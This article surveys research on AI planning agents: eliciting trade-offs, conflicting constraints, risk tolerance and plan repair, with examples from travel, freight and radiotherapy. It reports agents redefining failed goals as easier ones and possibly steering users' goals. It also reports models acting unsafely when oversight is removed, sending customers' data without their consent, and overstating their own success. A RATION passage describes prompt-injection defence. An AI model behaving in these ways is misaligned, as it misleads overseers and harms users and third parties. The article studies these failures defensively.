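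To test agents on this, Zhang and colleagues adapted travel requests from *TravelPlanner* (2024), a benchmark of 1,225 queries, and shopping requests from DeepPlanning, a newer benchmark. Their software added details that users might weigh against each other, such as how often a flight is on time, and searched the available options for a trade-off. It then created a simulated user who would accept this trade-off but hadn't mentioned it in the request. They kept the 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks in which the trade-off made a clear difference.

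Each simulated user has six preferences of differing importance, a flexible budget, and one deal-breaker. The agent can request feedback up to ten times, each time either asking about one attribute, such as meal prices, or showing the user a complete plan. A language model phrases the user's replies without numbers. The agent then submits a revised specification, and a separate planner, which can't communicate with the user, looks for a plan that meets it.

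Given the original request, this planner (Gemini 3.6 Flash) produced an acceptable plan on 12% of the travel tasks. Adding the one correct trade-off to the request raised that to 55%. A request with no conditions succeeded on only 8%, because only about 0.06% of the possible itineraries in a typical task were acceptable. Adding the trade-off raised the success rate of a second planner, GPT-6 Luna, from 14% to 47%. In shopping, it raised the first planner's rate from 26% to 38% and the second's from 22% to 57%. These gains are large partly because Zhang and colleagues excluded every task in which the trade-off didn't matter. The gains therefore measure the effect of a missing trade-off, but not how many real requests are missing one.

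None of the 14 agent systems tested on travel came close to finding all the acceptable plans. The best admitted 32% of them by weight, compared with 54% for the correct trade-off. In shopping, the best admitted 13%, compared with 53%. The plans the systems admitted were often about as good as those the correct trade-off admitted, so their main fault was staying too close to the original request. In about three quarters of their actions, they asked the user questions or checked candidate plans themselves, and in only about a tenth did they show the user a plan.

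Zhang and colleagues then restricted the agent to one way of working at a time, on the travel tasks and with the same budget of ten units. The table gives the average weighted F1 (from 0 to 100) and how often the Gemini planner then produced an acceptable plan.

| What the agent could do | F1 with Gemini 3.6 Flash | Acceptable plan | F1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
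| Ask questions | 5.3 | 22% | 2.6 | 14% |
| Revise without consulting the user | 3.5 | 19% | 5.1 | 19% |
| Show single plans outside the request | 15.0 | 35% | 13.8 | 39% |
| Show pairs of plans to test a guessed trade-off | 12.3 | 26% | 12.1 | 32% |

Even the correct trade-off scored only 21.5 on this scale. The agents that showed plans got most of their benefit from about the first four units of feedback. After that, they kept admitting more acceptable plans, but they admitted unacceptable ones at the same rate, and the planner did no better.

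One task shows why questions achieved so little. The request was for a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah on $1,400, with lodging rated at least 3.0 and restaurants that listed at most two cuisines on average. Only three of the 23 restaurants listed two or fewer. The simulated user cared a lot about the price of meals and very little about the number of cuisines. Only 20 of the 7.4 million possible trips met the request, and the planner couldn't find any of them. The correct trade-off allowed up to six cuisines if meals cost at most $56 on average. Under those terms 2,680 trips qualified, 81% of them acceptable, and the planner found one.

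The agent that could only ask questions spent all ten units on them. It correctly learned that the user generally preferred fewer cuisines and had no strong view on the cost of transport, but it changed nothing. The rules let it ask which direction the user preferred on one attribute, or how important that attribute was, but not what it needed to know about cut-offs or trading one thing for another. This ruled out Keeney and Raiffa's kind of question. Zhang and colleagues have good reasons to think that people would struggle to answer that kind, but their experiment shows only that a narrow kind of question works badly.

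The evidence on the final plans is also weaker than the F1 scores suggest. When Gemini 3.6 Flash showed single plans, its F1 score was nearly double what it reached when it could use its feedback as it liked, but the planner delivered an acceptable plan about equally often (35% against 31–36%). Agents that showed plans found more of what the user wanted but also included more that she didn't want.

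The request in the Savannah example is also odd, because a traveller who cares mainly about the price of food would more likely mention the price than limit the number of cuisines. To check whether their simulated users were realistic, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students to choose on behalf of a described traveller between a plan that met the original request and one that didn't. When the second plan offered the trade-off that the simulated user would accept, students chose it in 42 of 60 cases. When it offered something the traveller didn't care about, they chose it in 11 of 60. Most students agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time.

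It is reassuring that people who read a traveller's list of priorities draw roughly the same conclusions as the program. But the students were choosing for somebody else, and the description told them what that traveller cared about. The study can't show that real travellers would give up their own conditions when they see a better plan, or that they would react to ten plans in a row as the program does. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their simulated users have fixed preferences and judge each plan exactly, whereas real people may change their minds, contradict themselves or settle for a plan that is good enough.

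### Preferences that change during planning

Sun and colleagues interviewed a traveller who moved her travel dates to catch the whale-watching season. She may always have been willing to change a trip to see whales, but nobody had suggested it. Or she may have had no such preference until she read about them. In the first case a system has to discover what she wants, and in the second she is still working it out, partly from what the system shows her.

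Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation*, build the second case into their framework, HAI-Co2. They use a utility U_t(x) to represent how good the user considers a candidate solution x at time t. The utility can combine several criteria, such as cost and speed, and it can change over time because the user's goals can change as the work goes on. Neither the user nor the AI knows U_t directly, but the user's choices, comments and edits give evidence of it. The AI keeps an estimate of U_t and has to find a solution that scores well on that estimate while also improving the estimate.

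The running example is a program that simulates a double pendulum. The system offers two outlines, and the user picks one, deletes two of its modules and adds another for handling errors. The system writes down rules based on these choices, for instance that the user likes a detailed, modular design and doesn't want a utilities module. It uses the rules to choose among its next drafts and then asks the user to compare two finished programs.

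If the manager's preferences change in this way, the set of acceptable plans is no longer fixed. She might truly reject anything over $5,000 before she sees plan C, but not afterwards. Recall and precision then depend on when someone measures them, and perhaps on the order in which the agent showed her the plans.

An agent that helps to form a person's goals can also steer those goals toward what is convenient for the agent. Dutta and colleagues regard this as a considerable risk, and mention language models that failed to reach a goal and redefined it as an easier one. They suggest that the user's preferences should take priority when they conflict with the AI's, and that a second agent, which the first can't influence, should alert the user to any change of objective that the first didn't clearly communicate. They also propose training agents to follow rules, such as announcing changes.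 They wrote a position paper and didn't test whether any of these safeguards works.

The agent might show the manager five plans in a row that cost between $5,100 and $5,900, until $5,200 looks cheap and she raises her limit. The specification would look the same if she had raised it after comparing plans A and C and thinking about it. A visible history would help distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues recommend that constraints stay on the screen and remain adjustable throughout planning, so that a person can go back to what she said earlier. Each constraint could easily also show who changed it, when, and which plan was being considered.

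Some preferences can't be settled before the plan begins. The traveller who wanted maple leaves had faced long waiting lists at restaurants on an earlier trip, so she stopped choosing restaurants in advance and decided on the spot. Sun and colleagues count deferring a decision as an action in its own right, and found that the AI tools in their study tended to fill every slot.

### Conditions that conflict

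Sometimes no plan can meet the specification. Suppose the manager asks for a cost of at most $5,000, a chance of lateness of at most 5%, and her usual haulier, which plans A and C use. Plan A is too likely to be late, plan C costs too much, and plans B and D each fail several conditions. If the model reports only that no plan qualifies, she has to guess which condition to give up.

A useful answer starts with the smallest group of conditions that can't all hold, which here is the cost limit and the limit on lateness. The condition about the haulier isn't in that group, so she would gain nothing by giving it up. The next step is to look for small changes that would make a plan possible. Raising the cost limit by $200 would allow plan C, and raising the limit on lateness to 10% would allow plan A. Solvers, programs that search systematically for a plan that meets formal conditions, can do both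 steps. Zhang and colleagues review research on finding corrections that are small or that change only low-priority conditions.

But it is hard to say which correction is smaller when one is in dollars and the other in percentage points. An extra $200 raises the cost limit by 4%, while going from 5% to 10% doubles the lateness limit, but these proportions don't show which change the manager would mind more. At $400 for each percentage point of lateness, plan C is $1,200 better for her than plan A. Someone with less to lose from an empty stand might prefer A. So the system should show her both corrections and their consequences. It could tell her that no plan under $5,000 gets lateness below 5%, that spending $5,200 brings it down to 4%, and that the cheapest plan leaves it at 10%.

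Human travel agents routinely challenge unworkable requests and propose alternatives. One agent interviewed by Sun and colleagues had clients who wanted to visit the Maldives in four days, most of which the flights would take up. Another had a group that had bought tickets to Paris during the 2024 Olympics, hoping to go sightseeing as usual. The AI tools in the study didn't challenge requests like these. One participant told Gemini that he wanted to stay in the north of a place he didn't know, and also named a waterfall that turned out to be in the south. The itinerary included the waterfall and didn't mention the distance. Another participant was planning a trip around a conference, and Gemini scheduled leisure activities during the sessions. These were 2024 tools, which each person used for about half an hour, and newer ones may well catch such obvious clashes.

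Benchmarks show that models have trouble resolving conflicts as well as noticing them. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) includes 134 scenarios in which a traveller has a fixed budget and then adds a wish, such as eating at well-rated restaurants a certain number of times "if possible". The budget is too low to cover the wish, so the model should drop the wish. GPT-4o instead broke the budget in 59% of the scenarios and Llama 3.1 70B in 62%.

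The order of the conditions also mattered. On a separate set of 120 requests, GPT-4o's plans met the budget 63% of the time when the budget was the last condition given, and 47% of the time when another condition, such as room type, came after it. The latest message seems to carry too much weight, which is a serious fault when people revise a plan by adding messages. Both models date from 2024, but the pattern is worth watching for in any model.

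Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPlanBench*, tested newer models on 307 household tasks in which the constraints stay hidden until a plan breaks them. For example, a model that suggests ironing to get the wrinkles out of a suit may learn that there is no iron in the house (a world constraint) or that the user worries about very hot tools (a user constraint), and it then has to plan again. The standard version has about 20 hidden constraints of each kind per task. GPT-5 did best, with a good plan that met every constraint on 68% of the tasks. Most of the ten models scored below 45%.

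They also tried two remedies. Repeating all the known constraints at every turn helped models respect them but raised the overall score by less than three points for three of the four models tested. Telling a model which aspect of its plan was weak raised the score by about ten points, but the share of plans that met all the constraints fell by 20 to 40 points. Models seemed to fix what the latest comment was about and break something they had got right before. It is therefore safer to check each revised plan against every constraint, including those nobody has mentioned for a while.

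User constraints were harder for the models than constraints from the world. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single preference can rule out many tools at once. For example, the worry about heat rules out irons, steamers and hair dryers. They acknowledge that real preferences are softer and vaguer than those in their benchmark, where a user never gives up a condition for something better.

A system that asks about a user's conditions only when those conditions conflict will also miss the problem that Zhang and colleagues studied. The Savannah request contained no conflict, and 20 trips satisfied it, but the user would have preferred thousands of others.

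### Conditions that people call non-negotiable

Suppose the manager says that $5,000 is her absolute limit, then accepts plan C, which exceeds it but is safer. Her limit was a preference and not a hard constraint, since she was willing to give it up for a safer plan. The distinction depends on what she would do, and a model can't tell that from how firmly she states the limit.

The benchmarks disagree about how to treat the most common limit, the budget. Oh and colleagues treat it as a hard constraint and count any plan that exceeds it as a failure, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a preference. Their simulated user hardly minds a plan that costs 10% more than the budget but strongly objects to one that costs twice the budget. In the Savannah task, the user accepted a $1,514 trip on a $1,400 budget but firmly rejected a room rated 1.0, because the lodging rating was the deal-breaker.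 The request stated both conditions in the same form, and the agent didn't know which one was firm. A model that learned to exceed budgets on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark would fail on Oh and colleagues' benchmark.

The manager's limit may have been hard at first, and she may have changed her mind when she learned how much safety $200 could buy. In the terms of Dutta and colleagues, U_t changed. The reason she raised the limit makes no difference to today's plan, but it matters for the next one. If she always exaggerates her limits, next year's $5,000 will be soft too. If she gave in because she was tired of looking at plans, the limit should go back to where it was.

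For this reason it's best to record an exception as narrowly as possible. The manager accepted $5,200 for a plan with a 4% chance of being late, but that doesn't make $5,200 her budget for every plan. The agent that showed single plans in the Savannah task made this mistake. It raised the budget step by step to $1,538 and the limit on cuisines to four, without recording what the user got in return. The resulting specification allowed 47,420 trips, and the user would have rejected 59% of them.

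Other limits don't move because other people set them. The manager can give up her own $5,000 limit, but the $6,000 cap belongs to the finance department, and she can't lift it on her own, however good the plan is. Plan B, which breaks the cap, might still be worth showing her with a note that it needs approval from finance, particularly if plan C falls through. Dutta and colleagues make a similar point about programming, where having code that runs is about as hard a constraint as there is. They note that a program that doesn't run can still be valuable if the error is easy to fix. When a system marks a condition as hard, it would therefore help to record who could relax it.

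Sun and colleagues propose that travellers mark each constraint as strict, negotiable or exploratory, and that the system then shows which parts of a plan become impossible as they adjust it. This is better than treating every constraint alike, but people will still mark some constraints as strict that they would give up. The system can test a strict constraint by showing one plan that breaks it and offers a lot in return, saying clearly that the plan breaks it, and accepting the answer. The test takes the user a few seconds if the constraint really is strict, but without it she may never find out about a better plan that she would have accepted.

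When breaking a condition could hurt someone, the system shouldn't rely on the user's rejections to learn that the condition is strict. If a traveller says she has a nut allergy, it shouldn't suggest an excellent restaurant that cooks with peanuts and leave her to reject it, because she might not read the plan closely enough to notice.

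## Setting a risk tolerance

A model can check a restaurant's menu against a nut allergy, but it can't rule out a late shipment. The trade-fair manager wants her equipment in the hall by Monday, and all three of her plans could miss that deadline. Even air freight, the safest, is late 2% of the time. If she treated arrival by Monday as a hard constraint, she would have to reject all three. So she also has to set a risk tolerance, meaning how often she can accept a missed deadline and how much she will pay to miss it less often.

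Risk perception is how likely or how bad a person believes an outcome to be. Suppose two managers both reject plan A as too risky. One remembers two late trucks last spring and thinks the haulier delivers late a third of the time, so she might accept the plan if she saw the haulier's records. The other believes the model's estimate of a 10% chance of late delivery and finds even that too high, so she needs a different plan. The model can't tell from "too risky" which manager it is dealing with, but it can ask her how likely she thinks a late delivery is.

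People also use "risk tolerance" for two separate settings: how risky a plan may be, and which risky actions the model may take without asking. The manager might accept a 5% chance of an empty stand and still want the agent to check with her before it pays a nonrefundable deposit. A more nervous colleague might refuse any plan above 2% but let the agent book whatever an acceptable plan requires. A single slider from "cautious" to "bold" couldn't represent either person's preferences.

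### Three measures of a plan's risk

There are several ways to turn a risk tolerance into a rule a planner can apply, and they give different results for the trade fair, where a late arrival costs $40,000.

| Plan | Price | Chance of being late | Expected cost | Average cost of the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | 10% | $8,000 | $44,000 |
| B | $7,000 | 2% | $7,800 | $23,000 |
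| C | $5,200 | 4% | $6,800 | $37,200 |

Plan C has the lowest expected cost, which is the price plus the average loss from lateness. This holds for any loss between $20,000 and $90,000, so the manager doesn't need to know the loss exactly. But expected cost counts one loss of $40,000 the same as forty losses of $1,000. That makes sense for a firm that goes to many fairs, but much less for one that a single empty stand could bankrupt.

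A chance constraint limits the probability that a plan fails in a stated way, and the planner picks the cheapest plan within that limit. It picks plan A with a limit of 10%, C with 5% and B with 2%. The rule is easy to state and check, but it doesn't account for the size of the loss. With a 5% limit, the planner would pick C whether an empty stand cost $4,000 or $4 million.

The average cost of the worst 5% of cases, which people in finance call conditional value at risk or expected shortfall, does take the size of the loss into account. If the equipment went by plan C a hundred times, the worst five trips would be the four late ones, at $45,200 each, and one on-time trip at $5,200, for an average of $37,200. Plan B would have only two late trips among its worst five, so it is the best plan by this measure. The measure is cautious, but once a plan is late more than 5% of the time, all of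 its worst cases are late ones. A truck that failed half the time would therefore score the same as plan A.

If the finance department's $6,000 cap stays in place, it rules out B, and C is then the best option under the cautious measure too. A model could report the results with and without the cap, so that the manager can see how much safety she gives up by keeping it.

Planning researchers adopted chance constraints because minimising risk alone made their schedules too conservative. Fang, Yu and Williams argued in *Chance-Constrained Probabilistic Simple Temporal Problems* that such schedules give up too much of what the user wanted, and that a planner should get the best result it can within a stated risk limit. A single limit may not suit the whole plan, and *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) allows different limits for different parts.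 The manager could accept a 5% chance that the stand is empty but only a 1% chance that the haulier damages an expensive prototype.

### A planner that negotiates the limit

When no plan fits within the risk limit, the person has to relax that limit or another constraint. *Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) describes a planner for ocean expeditions that proposes what to relax. For each uncertain duration, the software chooses a range of outcomes that the schedule will cover. The chances of falling outside these ranges must add up to less than the risk limit. If the software can't meet every time limit for all the outcomes inside the ranges, it finds the conditions that clash and looks for the changes the user would mind least, using weights for how much the user minds each one. It can shift the ranges,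 which moves risk from one part of the schedule to another, relax a time limit, or raise the risk limit if the user allows that.

In one example, a scientist at 8:00 wants to send an underwater robot to a volcano that should erupt at around 10:00, give or take half an hour. The trip takes 45 minutes each way, and collecting samples takes 30 minutes. She wants the robot back by 11:00, with less than a 5% risk of missing the eruption or breaking another condition. These requirements are unrealistic because the robot can be back in time only if the eruption begins by 9:45, so the mission would fail about 70% of the time.

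The software proposes 4 hours and 10 minutes, but the scientist allows only four hours. It then proposes raising the risk limit to 7.3%. On a bell curve centred on 10:00, this is the chance that the eruption starts before the robot can arrive at 8:45, or after 10:45, too late for the robot to get home in time. She refuses, so the software proposes making the return trip six minutes shorter. This extends the window to 10:51 and lowers the risk to about 5%, and she agrees.

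The scientist gave up an hour of her schedule but refused another 2.3 percentage points of risk, and this preference became clear only after the software proposed both. The researchers wrote the dialogue as an illustration, so it doesn't show how real scientists would respond. *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty*, a later version of the work, lists several repairs in order of preference, which would let a scientist compare six minutes with 2.3 points of risk without refusing one offer to see the next.

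### When the model's probabilities are wrong

Yu and colleagues sensibly trust people to weigh risk against reward but have software estimate the risk, because people are bad at estimating risk in complicated problems. Their software worked from probability distributions that somebody had supplied, whereas a language model often generates its own.

Suppose the rental in plan C falls through in 80% of the cases where the truck is late, rather than the 40% the model assumed. Plan C is then late 8% of the time, which breaks the 5% limit. Its expected cost rises from $6,800 to $8,400, going from the lowest of the three plans to the highest. The average cost of its worst 5% of cases rises to $45,200, also the highest. The manager stated her risk tolerance correctly and it hasn't changed, but the model's error has left her with the wrong plan.

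A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. In recent studies, language models were fairly well calibrated on outside events. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven model versions on football matches and found no consistent bias in their probabilities. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four agents were underconfident, since their top picks won more often than they had predicted. That may partly be luck, because favourites in that tournament also did better than the betting odds implied.

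The agents in the World Cup study could also bet on their forecasts. They mostly picked the same winners, but their results ranged from a loss of $275 to a gain of $650, largely because they staked different amounts. Gemini staked the most of the four, $8,660 over 103 bets, while Claude staked the least and bet most often on draws and underdogs. Two models with similar forecasts may therefore take quite different risks, and if the manager doesn't set a tolerance, the level of risk will in effect depend on which model she uses.

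Models tend to overestimate their own chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of completing a task before, during and after the attempt. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models from three families on 1,140 short programming tasks, and every model overestimated how many it would solve. The overestimate seemed to be shrinking in newer Claude models, but not in newer GPT or Llama models. That experiment left out extended reasoning, so current models may do better.

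Frontier models can still be overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 open problems in a branch of geometry and estimated its chance of solving each one. The estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have earned a better Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. The forecasts did contain some information, because given one problem that the model solved and one that it didn't, there was a 71% chance that it had given the solved one the higher probability. Similarly, *LLM-SoccerArena* found that models forecast matches more accurately when they reported more confidence.

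Whether a truck is late, like the result of a football match and unlike success on a programming task, doesn't depend on the model's ability. But football has published odds and long records, and a small haulier may have neither. The plan also depends on the agent carrying out its own steps correctly. Suppose it reserves the rental for the wrong day one time in five and doesn't notice. The backup then fails 52% of the time instead of 40%, and plan C's chance of lateness rises from 4% to 5.2%, just over the limit. The model's estimate probably omits this kind of error, which is the kind models estimate least accurately.

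The agent may not be able to make up for this by watching its own progress. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined signals of uncertainty during long research tasks and concluded that early uncertainty can't predict failure. It helps more to tell the model to treat the assessment as a search for bugs, which was the best calibrated of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried.

So the manager can put more weight on the model's ranking of her plans than on its exact percentages. But a ranking isn't enough for a chance constraint, because she has to know whether the risk is above or below 5%. It would help if the model also reported the level of risk at which its recommendation would change. Plan C has the lowest expected cost as long as its chance of lateness is below 6.5%, and it meets her limit as long as that chance is no more than 5%. The manager may not know whether an estimate of 4%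 is right, but she can probably find out from the rental firm whether it fails half the time.

### Finding out how much risk someone accepts

Asking for a number is the quickest method, but most people have never had to decide what chance of an empty stand is acceptable, and "at most 5%" may just be a figure that sounds careful. One check is to work out what it implies. If the manager lowered her limit to 3%, she would have to pay $1,800 more for plan B to reduce her risk by two percentage points. At $40,000 per late arrival, that reduction would save her $800 on average. She may have good reasons to pay the extra $1,000, but she should know about it.

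Economists often measure risk tolerance by asking people to choose between gambles. The manager could say whether she would rather pay $1,000 for certain or face a 2% chance of losing $40,000, then answer again as the certain payment goes up or down. The average loss from the gamble is $800, so the payment at which she switches shows how much more than that she will pay to avoid the risk. These questions are precise but artificial, and people who answer them sensibly may choose differently when the risk is real, such as the manager's own boss standing at the empty booth.

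A model can also estimate her risk tolerance from her reactions to plans. If she prefers C to A, she is willing to pay $1,200 to remove six points of risk, so a point is worth at least $200 to her. If she prefers C to B, a point is worth at most $900. These two choices between real options narrow the range considerably without any questions about probability. The range is still wide, and it assumes that she believed the percentages. If she chose C because she distrusts airlines, the model's estimate of her tolerance will be wrong.

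All three methods are sensitive to framing, which is how a question describes the same facts. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. The usual explanation is that people avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses.

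A planning model chooses a frame whenever it describes a plan. "Arrives on time 96% of the time" and "leaves the stand empty one time in 25" are both true of plan C. The model could also say that C costs 30% more than A, or that it removes 60% of the risk. The period the risk covers also matters. A 5% chance of lateness sounds small for one fair, but a firm that accepts it at ten fairs a year has a 40% chance of at least one empty stand, if the fairs are independent. If the model shows the same risk in two or three ways, including the number of failures in a hundred trips, the manager can notice whether her answer depends on the wording, though the description still won't be neutral.

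### How clinicians set the trade-off in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planners have for years set risk tolerances by reacting to plans. Radiation that kills a tumour also damages nearby organs, so planners have to accept some chance of side effects for a better chance of controlling the cancer. In the traditional method, a planner gives each objective a weight, the software computes a plan, and the planner changes the weights and runs it again. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, note that the physician often first sees the dose distribution when it is time to approve the plan. Many physicians accept the plan because it meets the written goals, though they might have preferred another compromise.

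Newer software computes a set of plans in advance, none of which can improve on one objective without getting worse on another. The physician sets preferences by moving a slider for each objective, and the software blends the plans and redraws the dose immediately. Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, describe a version in which the planner can also lock a limit on the same screen, making it a hard constraint that no later adjustment can break. They locked the limits for the spinal cord and brainstem and the dose to the two most important target areas, then used the sliders to reduce the dose to the swallowing muscles.

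In ten patients with throat cancer, this lowered the average dose to the swallowing muscles by 2.0 to 3.4 gray, the unit of radiation dose. In three patients, coverage of the area that receives a lower, preventive dose fell slightly below its goal. The sliders were also imprecise. The final plan's maximum doses could differ from those on the screen by up to 1.8 gray, and repeated runs on the same patient did not produce the same set of plans.

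Müller and colleagues gave the sliders to physicians and compared their plans with the ones that planning staff had made for the same 22 patients. The physicians chose differently, and for prostate cancer they protected the bladder and rectum more and accepted a little less coverage of the safety margin around the target. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was theirs. They preferred the staff's plan in 12 cases and their own in five, and had no preference in the other five.

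The difference wasn't statistically significant, and another physician who rated the prostate plans preferred the slider versions five times to three. But the slider setting a person chooses while exploring may not be the one she prefers when she sees finished plans, so it may not show her actual risk tolerance. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that choices also depend on the physician's experience.

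Planners are beginning to use language models in this loop. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a system in which a physician can ask in words for less radiation to an organ. An agent recommends changes to the objectives, and the optimiser computes a new plan after the physician confirms them.

*Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) measured what planners' edits to AI-made plans achieved for 78 patients with throat cancer. Planners spent about two hours adjusting each plan. The share of plans that met the coverage goal for the preventive target area rose from 78% to 89%, but the estimated risk of moderate or worse swallowing problems fell only from 15.9% to 15.5%. The researchers consider reductions of this size probably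 too small to matter clinically.

van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*, separated two kinds of edit, using the records of 101 patients. Software had outlined the target and nearby organs and then planned the dose. With no edits at all, the estimated chance of controlling the tumour was below 95% in 23% of patients. Correcting the outline of the target and planning again removed every one of these cases. Adjusting the dose plan by hand raised the share of plans that met all six clinical goals from 59% to 88%, but barely changed the estimated tumour control or side effects. Both studies rely on formulas that predict outcomes from dose, and neither followed what happened to the patients.

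The edits that mattered most corrected factual errors about where the target was. Much of the other work went into meeting thresholds, and van Acht and colleagues say that experts will work to meet a goal that a plan misses by a few hundredths of a gray. A chance constraint encourages the same behaviour. If plan C's estimated lateness rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, a strict 5% limit would make the manager switch to plan B, which costs $1,800 more, though plan C's risk had hardly changed. A model should therefore show her any plan that narrowly misses the limit and costs much less.

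### Which risky actions an agent may take

A person who sets a limit on an agent's actions needs the agent to notice when it is about to cross that limit. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 328 cases. Models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when given a general description of an action, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They recognised it 78% of the time on average when they read the record of an agent taking the action. When the models were themselves the agent, at most 26% of their runs were completely safe.

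The cases all came from runs in which some agent had already done something risky, so the low figure doesn't describe ordinary work. Most of the models also date from 2024. The gap still suggests a remedy, which is to have a second copy of the same model criticise each proposed action before the agent takes it. This raised GPT-4o's share of safe runs from 9% to 72%, while telling the agent to be careful raised it only to 54%.

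*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models by changing one feature of a situation at a time and asking each model for its next action. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27% to 40% when there wasn't. Oversight had the largest effect. When the researchers removed the chance for someone to review the action first, models acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases they had previously handled safely. Other language models judged the actions and agreed with people about safety 79% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

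Ordinary vague requests can also lead to risky actions. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to book theatre seats for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time", when several cards are on file and nobody has listed the leads. A safe agent would ask, since guessing in effect sets the user's tolerance for a wrong booking.

Alternatively, limits can be enforced outside the model. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks every action an agent proposes. It blocks actions that exceed limits from the user's request, such as at most $200 per transfer or three e-mails in total. Other limits come from past runs of similar tasks. If an agent makes more tool calls than 95% of those runs did, the software pauses it, tells it to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. Running totals matter because a series of permitted actions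 can add up to harm. With only a $200 limit per transfer, an agent could spend the manager's whole $6,000 in 30 payments.

The researchers designed this mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. On the hardest of four benchmarks, it cut successful attacks from 39% to 17% without reducing the agent's usefulness. It is a cruder measure of risk tolerance, because the thresholds from past runs reflect what agents usually do rather than what the user would accept. The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, since deleting one customer database is worse than running fifty unnecessary searches.

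### When other people bear the harm

So far the manager's firm has borne the losses from its own late trucks. Suppose the model finds that plan A would be late only 4% of the time if the driver drove through the night without a break. The plan is cheap and meets her 5% limit, but it moves the risk onto the driver and everyone else on the road. Her tolerance for an empty stand doesn't show how much danger they would accept, and she has no authority to accept it for them.

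It therefore makes sense to set a separate limit for each group that could be harmed, which the chance constraints for different parts of a plan already allow. The model shouldn't trade one limit against another just to improve the total. Asking everyone affected is usually impossible, so laws and professional standards have to substitute for their consent. Limits on driving hours do this for road users, and van Acht and colleagues judged the target dose against nationally agreed Dutch criteria.

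Standards still leave room for choices, and the wrong person can end up making them. Müller and colleagues argue that physicians should make the trade-offs in radiotherapy because they have the training. That is a good reason to prefer them to planning staff, but the patient will have to live with a dry mouth or a returning tumour. A physician can explain what the sliders do and ask the patient which outcome she fears more.

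In one of Shang and colleagues' cases, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company. When the user approved the transfer in advance and became unavailable, the models sent the data. An agent that follows its user's risk tolerance might reasonably do that, but nobody had asked the customers, who bore the risk.

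## What the model does with a revision

Suppose the trade-fair manager has accepted plan C, with its $4,000 truck and $1,200 backup rental. A colleague then tells her that the rental firm let him down last year, and she asks the model not to use it. The model can replan the whole trip, or keep the truck and look for another rental firm.

### Planning afresh or repairing the old plan

Replanning solves the revised problem without regard to the old plan, while plan repair keeps as much of the old plan as it can. Plan stability is how close the new plan stays to the old one. *Plan stability* (2006), by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, compared the two approaches when the world surprises the planner and when the goal changes. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports that in one set of those tests, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step and replanning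 changed 66%. Repair was also faster, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). Repair isn't guaranteed to be faster, because Nebel and Koehler proved in the 1990s that reusing a plan can, in the worst case, be as hard as starting again.

Allen and Ferguson wrote that a plan should change only minimally when someone adds a constraint, because a system that finds a new optimal plan each time may change everything, which confuses and frustrates the user. People also build plans a piece at a time, and with each remark they assume that the earlier pieces are still there. If the manager objects to a rental firm and gets back a different truck on a different day, she has to check the truck again and perhaps call the warehouse that was going to load it.

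A planner can account for this by minimising the plan's cost plus a penalty for each booking it changes. Suppose replacing only the rental brings the total price to $5,600, while a new route with the same 4% chance of lateness costs $5,500 but changes both bookings.

| Option | Price | Bookings changed | Total with a $50 penalty | Total with a $100 penalty | Total with a $300 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
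| Replace the rental only | $5,600 | 1 | $5,650 | $5,700 | $5,900 |
| New route | $5,500 | 2 | $5,600 | $5,700 | $6,100 |

The repair is the better plan when the penalty is more than $100 per booking. The right penalty depends on the cancellation fees, phone calls and checking that a change would mean for the manager. It could be zero for a booking that nobody has made or reviewed yet. If the penalty is too high, the model will reject worthwhile changes. With a penalty of $1,000, for example, it would keep the truck unless a new route cost less than $4,600.

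Tewari generalises this penalty as a "stability price" for each action that a revision changes. In this theory, an agent should repair a plan when the damage is shallow, plan afresh when it is deep, and give up or ask a person when even a fresh plan isn't worthwhile. A higher stability price favours repair in more cases. The theory also implies that if planning took no effort, the only reason to keep a worse plan would be that others depend on it. Language models have greatly reduced the effort of drafting a plan, so the main reason to repair one is now the disruption that replacing it would cause people.

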